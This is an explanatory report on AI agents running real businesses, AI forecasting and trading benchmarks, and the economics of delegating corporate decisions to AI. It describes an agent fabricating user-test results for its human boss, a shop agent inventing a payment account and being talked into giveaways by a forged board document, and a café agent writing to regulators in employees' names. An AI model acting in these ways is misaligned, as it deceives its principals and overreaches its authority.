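A real business exposes an agent to situations that no simulator's designer thought of, such as customers who forge documents or a kitchen without a stove. However, nobody can rerun the business with a different manager. Since 2025, a few companies and one journalist have put language model agents in charge of small businesses and described what went wrong.

### Project Vend

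The best-documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In spring 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

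The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused to order harmful goods. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular in the office, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Its steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

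Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Around 1 April it wrote that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

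### What improved the shop's results

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports much better results. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to include machines in New York and London. The agents now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything.

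One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius's prices rose and customers waited longer, but its quotes became realistic.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on special requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop revenue just as discounts had. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so having one copy of a model supervise another may not provide much of a check. A separate agent that designed merchandise worked better, partly because its job was clearly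 different.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Its staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped the shop even without those changes.

Employees then tried other tricks. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had backed a particular choice. Claudius believed the claim and eventually announced that a member of staff was the actual chief executive.

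Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had even more success with a machine in their newsroom, persuading the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. They produced a fake document in which the board suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit, according to a passage of the *Journal*'s report quoted on Hacker News. Cash accepted it after discussing it with Claudius. A later agent, Vendo, resisted similar attempts by journalists at Fortune (2026), so newer systems may be harder to fool.

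### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude, chose the shop's name, interior design and stock of books, candles and games. It also hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs and guarantees pay. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped with the lease and permits. Luna mistakenly scheduled no one for opening day but got an employee to come in at the last minute.

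According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna decided in August to fire an employee. A month later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises an SFGate article, described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence about sales. Andon Labs also has an unusual reason to keep a failing shop open, since its founders told Observer that they want to learn what agents can't do.

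Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. From April 2026, Mona sourced the coffee, set menu prices, hired staff, managed the accounts and applied for permits, according to Business Today (2026). Baristas made the coffee and received instructions on Slack.

The café started with a budget of about $21,000. By mid-May it had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), although much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) concluded that Mona was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, based on sales of 44,000 kronor in the first two weeks. Both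 articles cover the café's first month. To choose between them, a reader would need to know what a human manager would have sold from the same premises.

The mistakes are easier to judge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

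Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the cause was probably Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When earlier orders dropped out of it, Mona could no longer take them into account. Players of the beer game made a similar mistake even though their orders were written down in front of them.

Other errors affected people outside the café. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders, and it wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. The police sent back its application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street Mona had never seen. Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and wants a person to check messages before they go out. The café did pass a labour inspection, according to Fortune. By June, Mona was running on GPT-5.5, according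 to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), so its later results depend on two different models.

### HurumoAI

In a 2025 article for *Wired*, the journalist Evan Ratliff described founding HurumoAI, a software startup staffed by AI agents, with technical help from a Stanford student. The agent serving as chief technology officer phoned him with a fabricated report that user testing was finished and that the product ran 40 per cent better on phones.

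The agents' memory consisted of notes on what they had said and done, so an agent that invented a fact could later find it there and treat it as true. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the credit he had bought to run them. They were more useful in meetings with a fixed topic and a limit on how often each could speak. After about three months, the company had a working prototype of a tool that wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf.

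Ratliff had no human team building the same product, so the story can't show whether agents were faster or cheaper. Human employees also exaggerate their progress, and an executive who relies on invented test results from either people or agents may launch a product that isn't ready.

### Skyfall AI's three companies

In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software company for up to $1 million and have AI run it. The goal was to double revenue within six months. People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the systems and bank accounts, and file tax and regulatory papers.

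Skyfall has since bought three businesses, which it does not name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported on 9 November that one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent, while another's was 3 per cent below its level at purchase. The third was too new to assess. The figures come from Skyfall, which is promoting Steve, the network of agents that runs the businesses.

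One of the three appears to have beaten the target already, but Skyfall AI's press release gives no revenue in dollars, and a business that grows from $1,000 to $2,277 a month may have gained only a few customers. The release doesn't report costs either, so the growth could have come from advertising that cost more than it brought in. The growth was measured "over the last quarter", while Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of it may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall also set the target for a single company but bought three, which gave it three chances to reach the target.

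The second company's revenue had fallen for five years before it stabilised. Steve may have stabilised it, but a new human owner with money and fresh attention might have done the same.

Skyfall calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, yet its owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Before each action, software checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against the owner's rules. It then runs the action, with or without notifying the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In July the company's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, said that people should always remain responsible to some extent, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*. By this description, Steve mostly carries out a strategy that people have chosen.

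### Operational mistakes, manipulation and strategy

Most of the recorded failures were operational. Agents forgot orders and shifts, invented facts and sold goods below cost. At one of Skyfall's businesses, two agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Ordinary business software and procedures can prevent many such errors. A stock list would have helped Mona. Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles disputes like the one over the website update.

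Manipulation by customers matters more for anyone considering delegating bigger decisions. Anthropic's staff had little to gain beyond a cheap cube, whereas someone selling a company may gain millions by making it look healthier than it is. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice, which would be costly in a takeover negotiation. Few human chief executives would give up their powers because of a document from a customer, although human buyers also fall for doctored accounts.

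Some failures don't fit neatly into either group. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The employee may have been testing the agents, but the agents also failed to check the law.

The record contains almost no poor strategic choices, mainly because the agents made few strategic decisions. People made most of the large or hard-to-reverse commitments.

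| Business | Main decisions by the agent | Main decisions by people |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stock, prices, discounts | Opening the shop, expanding to other cities |
| Andon Market | Type of shop, design, stock, hiring | Three-year lease, budget |
| Stockholm café | Menu prices, suppliers, hiring | Lease, budget |
| Skyfall's companies | Daily work within the owner's rules | Which companies to buy, goals, business-critical decisions |

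Luna's choice of what kind of shop to open comes closest to a strategic decision. It shaped what followed, and if visitors find nothing useful there, it was probably a bad choice. But a shop can replace candles with something else within weeks. People signed the lease, which is much harder to undo. It costs $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget.

These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would choose a strategy, since someone who is bad at ordering bread could still be good at choosing markets. The invented test results and forgotten commitments are more worrying, because a strategic decision that relied on false results or overlooked existing commitments would be unsound even if the reasoning were good.

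### What one business can show

Some conclusions don't require a comparison group. Luna and Mona showed that an agent can hire staff and open a physical business with some human help. Buying 120 eggs for a café kitchen without a stove is also clearly a mistake.

Profit and loss are different because many new businesses fail under human managers too. Suppose that 40 per cent of similar shops fail within a year under a typical owner. A board thinks it equally likely that an agent is as good as that owner or that it is worse, with a failure rate of 60 per cent. If the agent's shop then fails, the probability that the agent is worse rises only from 50 to 60 per cent:

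(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

If the shop survives, that probability falls to 40 per cent.

A single business can still provide good evidence about routine decisions. The Stockholm café could let Mona order the bread on randomly chosen days and a barista order it on the others, then compare waste and shortages after two months. It can't run this test on a one-time decision such as signing its lease. Skyfall has announced a further $2 million to buy five more startups, and it could randomly choose which ones get human managers. That would be fairer than comparing each company with its own past, but five companies are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

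## AI in forecasting tournaments and live markets

A forecasting tournament can compare AI with people on hundreds of questions in a few months, whereas five companies would be too few to compare Skyfall's agents with human managers. Entrants give the probability of events such as OpenAI filing for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, and the organisers wait to see what happens. As the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) points out, the answers can't be in a model's training data because nobody knows them yet. The questions also concern the real world, which changes in ways that no simulator's designer chose.

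### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 per cent forecast therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

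If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score averages

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating makes the average score worse. The second part depends on how uncertain the event is. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 on events with a 70 per cent chance, so scores are hard to compare between people who answered different questions.

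Telling two good forecasters apart also takes many questions. If one correctly gives such events a 70 per cent chance and the other gives them 60 per cent, a reliable comparison needs about 660 questions, by the standard used earlier for a firm's decisions.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average the experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation and worse than someone who gave each outcome a one in three chance.

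Some people forecast much better than that. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Each year they put roughly the top 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, into special teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

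AI systems now compete with these or similar forecasters, who set a far higher standard than the average student in the beer game, and probably a higher one than the average director.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions are about published series such as share prices. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people estimate the chance of an event or bet on it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for news and break each question into smaller ones.

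If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was about 15 per cent. The institute that runs ForecastBench says the results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that the 39 superforecasters in the comparison answered only once, in July 2024. Their score rests on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, and AI systems have since answered different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment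 has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

### How much the crowd contributes

Entrants in ForecastBench receive, for each market question, the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. On a betting site, for example, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 40 cents, which implies a 40 per cent chance. An entrant can do quite well by repeating that figure.

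The table shows the scores Dominus reports for market questions in August 2026. They use the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the crowd's forecast | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the crowd's forecast | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the crowd's forecast | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
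| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the crowd's forecast, the simple models did little better than guessing, and even with it they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than an entry that copied the crowd would have.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the crowd's forecast, did better than that. But Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, a more recent price than the one they had received. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was demonstrably better.

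*Not So Fast* describes a related test by the *Financial Times*, which had an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025, for example, their probability of a rate cut stayed at 100 per cent while the market's was in the low nineties.

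A high score on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence that a system can form its own view of an uncertain market. Half of these questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders consider them almost settled. A board asking whether shoppers in Poland will accept its store format also usually has no market price to start from.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus runs a closer comparison, in which its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as bots at about the same time. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions.

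Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened, and is negative when the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 80 per cent to events that happened, the bots would score about −20 for giving 65 per cent and about −1.25 for giving 79 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
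| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference between the Pros and the bots was far too small to show that the Pros were better. But the spring result was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so near-equal averages don't prove equal skill either.

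Results also depend on which bots are included. The ten best bots matched the Pros in summer, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, because an open contest doesn't ensure that the best people enter or put much time into each question. Its writer is a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen.

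The same forecaster thinks AI lacks people's intuition for how things usually go. But he considers this intuition less important than he once did, because people often rely on it when analysis would take too long. Preseen's agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This weakens the claim that AI can't match human intuition, at least for questions with plenty of evidence to find.

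### Tests on past events

*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that some claims of AI beating superforecasters come from backtests. In a backtest, researchers ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. This is quick, but the model's training data may contain the answers. A model trained in 2025 and asked to pick shares for January 2023 may choose Nvidia because its training data covers the boom that followed.

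A small leak of answers into a model's training data can make it appear more accurate than human forecasters when it isn't. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20 and superforecasters score 0.19, where lower is better. If the model reproduces leaked answers to 10 per cent of the questions, it scores 0 on those and 0.18 overall, so it appears more accurate than the superforecasters.

Researchers can limit a backtest to events that happened after the model's training ended, but a web search may still turn up an article written after the forecast date or an old page that somebody has since updated. Even a backtest without leaks becomes less reliable if developers try hundreds of versions of a bot on the same questions and report only the best.

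Still, backtests are useful for improving a system. A developer can run a bot on old data, change its instructions and run it again as if for the first time, while a person can't forget how a question turned out. The developer can then use new questions to check whether the changes helped.

### Trading at live prices

Live trading tests also depend on outcomes that have not happened yet, and they require decisions about money. In the first season of Alpha Arena, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, ending on 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog (2025). GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Claude lost 31 to 63 per cent according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, while ForkLog's balances imply losses of 42 to 59 per cent. By either account, a trader who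 kept the $10,000 in cash would have come third. Bitcoin ended close to where it began, so buying and holding it would also have beaten those four models.

ForkLog (2025) reported that a month later a newer Grok model won the next season, with an average return of 12 per cent and a profit in all four contests. The model may have been better, but the season again lasted only two weeks, and the four contests shared the same market conditions.

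*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days from August to October 2025, using live prices and simulated trades. The models divided their money between cash and shares in 15 large American companies. In a separate test, they bet on ten Polymarket questions.

All 21 models made money on shares, with returns between 1.8 and 6.3 per cent, but only four beat the S&P 500 index, which rose by roughly 5 per cent over the same period. On Polymarket, returns ranged from −58 to +21 per cent, and 17 of the 21 models would have done better holding cash. Models that did well in one market were no more likely to do well in the other.

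Fifty days is too short a period to identify a good investor. The share portfolios' values fluctuated by about 10 per cent a year, or about 4.5 per cent over 50 days, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst models. An investor who beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would need about 31 years to show by the usual standard that the lead was real.

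The same model may also trade differently when run again. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports drastically different trades between runs, even with settings meant to remove randomness from the model's answers, and considers single live runs statistically unreliable. Other live tests have also been short. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that DeepFund lasted 24 days and describes another test that had been running for two months.

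Some results are more impressive. Hindustan Times reports that the AI forecasting company FutureSearch gained 6 per cent in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at the betting site Kalshi, and that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But the second figure was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Developers whose bots lose money are rarely written about, so failures are again undersampled.

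### Forecasting the effect of a decision

Even an accurate forecast may not help a board choose. If an AI system correctly predicts that sales will fall next year, the board still doesn't know whether a price cut would help. A conditional forecast, such as the probability that sales will fall if the firm cuts prices, seems closer to what the board needs. But like the delivery company's coupon records, a conditional forecast may reflect only an association, because firms often cut prices when demand is already weak.

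According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute, who are preparing a better test, think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions.

Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate function when they control the condition, such as which supplier to choose. That function forecasts the result of each option under stated assumptions about the intervention. Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well such methods work. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), an audit of models that forecast time series such as sales or electricity use, warns that firms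 increasingly use the models' "what-if" forecasts to set prices and policies. It recommends publishing each forecast with a measure of how far it treats association as causal effect.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested how well AI models forecast the effects of interventions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. The models had to predict the result from a report on the game's first 60 turns.

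All nine models forecast better on average when told about the change, so they did use the information. But the changed world could still be very hard to predict. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on those about the change of government. The second score is much worse than it would have got by always saying 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations. The tests covered only two kinds of change, and the game's computer opponents follow fixed rules.

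No good human comparison exists yet. Ten members of the public answered 24 ordinary questions about the game, and their combined forecasts were no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

### Longer horizons and turning points

Tournament questions usually resolve within months, while a strategic decision may take years to show results. In Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than always answering 50 per cent. The models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes. At the longest horizons, a civilisation's money fell below their 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, rather than the expected 10 per cent. A firm that set its cash reserves using such a forecast would run out far more often than it expected.

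Few studies have tested real long-range forecasts, even those made by people. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. A similar test of today's AI would finish around 2050, when nobody would still be using the same models. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible shortcut, which is to remove a model's knowledge of recent decades and have it forecast them. This would work only if no trace of the later events remained in the model.

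Good scores may also depend on few things changing during a tournament. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits most questions, but a board stands to lose most when the status quo ends.

Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5 per cent, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. The Millennium Problems are a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that both people and AI systems rely too heavily on past rates of progress when progress is accelerating. A single miss would be weak evidence of this, since about one in twenty events with a 5 per cent chance should happen.

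## When it makes sense to hand over the decision

A board can sensibly delegate a decision to an AI system that makes mistakes, as long as those mistakes do less harm than the board's own would. Economists have long studied when one person should delegate to another, because owners constantly hand decisions to managers who know more than they do but have slightly different goals.

### A condition for delegation

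*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares handing a decision to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for advice. Handing it over is better as long as the two sides' aims don't differ too much relative to how uncertain the person in charge is. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a trade-off between losing information and losing control.

A simplified version of the idea applies to AI. Suppose a retail chain has to choose how many stores to open abroad, and the cost of a mistake grows with its square, so 20 stores too many cost four times as much as 10 too many. The board's choices are right on average, but they scatter around the right number with a standard deviation of 10 stores. The AI system's choices scatter less, but on average it opens too many. If "error" means the scatter and "bias" the average excess, the board should delegate when

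(AI's bias)² + (AI's error)² < (board's error)².

With a bias of 5 and an error of 8, the AI system's average loss is 25 + 64 = 89. The board's average loss is 100, so the board should delegate. If the market shifts and the AI system's error rises to 9, its loss becomes 25 + 81 = 106, and the board should keep the decision. But the same shift may also raise the board's error. If that rises to 11, the board's loss is 121 and delegation is still better.

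The result is very sensitive to the AI system's error, because the system and the board break even when that error is about 8.7. To be reasonably sure that the error is 8 and not 8.7, a firm would need about 280 decisions for which it later learned the right answer, and no board makes that many strategic decisions. The board may also have its own bias. If pride tends to make it open four stores too many, its loss is 116.

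### Asking for advice instead

Dessein argues that advice loses information when the adviser wants something different from the decision-maker. Keeping the decision and taking only the AI system's advice may therefore be less safe than it seems.

Suppose the right number of stores is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the loss is the square of the error. A country manager knows the right number but always wants 10 more. If the board delegates, it gets 10 stores too many every time, which is a loss of 100. If it decides without knowing the right number, it opens 50, and the average loss is 833.

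If the board asks for advice, the manager has a reason to exaggerate, and the board knows this. At best, the manager can credibly reveal whether the right number of stores is above or below 30. The board then opens 65 stores if it is above and 15 if it is below, and loses about 308 on average. Delegating is therefore much better than asking, even though the manager always opens too many stores.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the two sides' aims are extremely different. One reason may be that an agent who expects a veto proposes what that person will accept instead of what suits the market.

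This argument only partly applies to AI. An AI system can have a bias without exaggerating to influence the decision. If the board knows that the system recommends five too many stores, it can subtract five and reduce the loss from 89 to 64, so a predictable adviser is more useful than a delegate. However, developers often train language models on people's approval, which may teach a model to recommend whatever a board likes to hear.

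The board could also average its own figure with the AI system's. If their errors are unrelated, the average loss falls to about 47, far below the loss from either figure alone. But if both learned from the same reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the board has already corrected the AI system's bias, the board's own figure adds nothing.

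### Irreversible decisions and the cost of finding out

In practice, the board doesn't know the AI system's error. Suppose it is equally likely to be 8 or 12, with a bias of 5 in both cases. The loss is then either 89 or 169, which averages 129. The average loss from delegating one decision is therefore 29 higher than the loss from keeping it.

A trial may still be worthwhile if the firm makes the same kind of decision many times, because it can keep a good system and drop a bad one. A good system saves 11 per decision, and the firm has a one in two chance of having one, so the trial gains an average of 5.5 per later decision. If ten decisions are enough to tell whether the system is good, the trial costs 290, and the firm needs about 53 later decisions to recover that.

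A shop that sets prices daily would recover the cost within two months of the trial. A board that makes two strategic decisions a year would need five years for the trial and then more than 26 years to recover the cost, and it would have replaced the system long before then.

In a cheaper kind of trial, the AI system records what it would do while people keep making the decisions. This works well for sales forecasts but badly for market entry, because if the system recommends Poland and the board chooses Spain, nobody learns how entering Poland would have turned out.

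Average losses can also hide rare disasters, which matter most when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose the chain goes bankrupt if it misses the right number of stores by more than 25. If errors follow the normal distribution, this happens in 1.2 per cent of the board's decisions and 0.6 per cent of the AI system's. But a different system with the same average loss of 89 could have a typical error of 5 in 97 per cent of cases and about 36 in the rest, and would bankrupt the chain in about 1.5 per cent of decisions. With such a system, the board should keep the decision or limit how many stores the system may open.

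### The delegation ladder

*Can AI Do Strategy?* places roles for AI, from analyst to chief executive, on what it calls the delegation ladder. Tasks at any of the essay's four levels of reasoning can in principle appear at any step of the ladder. The essay's main claim is that AI will enter strategy where "its performance is most measurable", not where the reasoning is deepest.

Four conditions determine how far a firm can go. The table applies them to two decisions of a supermarket chain.

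| Condition | Daily prices | Entering a foreign market |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can score decisions credibly and often | Sales figures arrive within days | Results take years, and nobody sees the alternative |
| It can contain or reverse mistakes | It can cap price changes and undo them | It can't easily leave long leases |
| It can state what counts as success | Profit, within a few rules | Growth, profit and risk may conflict |
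| It can assign responsibility and audit the system | A manager can check each price | Directors answer for the result, but the reasons are hard to audit |

The history of AI somewhat supports the claim. Researchers in speech recognition, including the IBM group led by Fred Jelinek, made progress by scoring programs on how well they transcribed speech, whether or not the programs followed linguistic theory.

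Another example, from strategy itself, is a study for the special issue in which Kumar and colleagues trained machine learning models on past acquisitions to predict how the stock market would react to new ones. According to the essay, such models can outperform human decision-makers at this. But the market's reaction reflects only what investors believe at the time, so a system that chose acquisitions by this measure might favour fashionable companies. The essay acknowledges the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

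The claim explains why firms delegate pricing before they delegate acquisitions. But according to the essay, AI is already widely used to summarise information, so it can also influence decisions that nobody measures.

For the top of the ladder, the essay recommends stress tests, clear rules on liability and "agent scorecards" that show a board how much risk a system tends to take. In a paper on AI in strategy, the economist Joshua Gans similarly proposes that AI's authority should differ between types of decision and widen as it proves effective. That is sensible for related decisions, but a thousand good price changes are weak evidence that a system can choose a company to buy.

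### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish prediction, which means using available information to fill in missing information, from judgement, which means working out how much each possible result is worth. They argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, judgement becomes more valuable because firms can use it in more decisions.

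Suppose an AI system correctly predicts that closing a factory will save 3 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs. The firm should close the factory only if it values each job at less than 15,000 a year. The board can't learn how much it values a job from a forecast of the savings, even a more accurate one.

The system could try to learn this by asking the board whether it would pay 50,000 a year to keep a job, then 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, and so on. If the figure lies between 0 and 100,000, ten consistent answers would narrow it to a range of about 100.

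Real boards are harder to learn from. Directors may sound more generous when answering hypothetical questions than they would be with real money. Past decisions did involve real money, but they reflect both the board's goals and its beliefs. A board that kept a loss-making factory open may have cared about the jobs or expected the factory to recover, and the records could look the same in both cases. Some strategic decisions, such as whether to sell customers' data, also involve a trade-off the board has never faced.

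People can delegate the choice of goals even when nobody can learn those goals exactly. Shareholders leave many of these choices to directors, and directors leave many to managers. A company could also leave them to an AI system, but a written goal nearly always omits something. In Back Bay Battery, for example, o3-mini overspent once it had a written goal. People also pursue badly written goals, as when a sales bonus leads staff to sell products that customers later return.

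Unlike a sales forecast, which is right or wrong whatever the board thinks of it, a prediction of what the board wants becomes wrong if the board changes its mind. The system therefore has to keep asking the board what it wants. This is a reason to leave people the final say on goals, even if the system is better at everything else.

### Who must answer for the decision

Company law gives some support to the argument from accountability. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the law puts a corporation's affairs under the direction of a board and requires each director to be a "natural person", so an AI system can't be a director. Delaware also requires the board to approve a merger, so a company can't leave that decision entirely to software.

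Still, few legal rules govern who works out the strategy. Delaware courts generally don't second-guess a business decision if the directors had no conflict of interest, acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. A board that studies an AI system's proposal, questions it and adopts it may well meet this standard, even if the proposal fails.

A board's approval doesn't guarantee that the directors used their own judgement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a case that didn't involve AI, the Delaware Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't read the agreement. Delaware has since allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for this kind of negligence.

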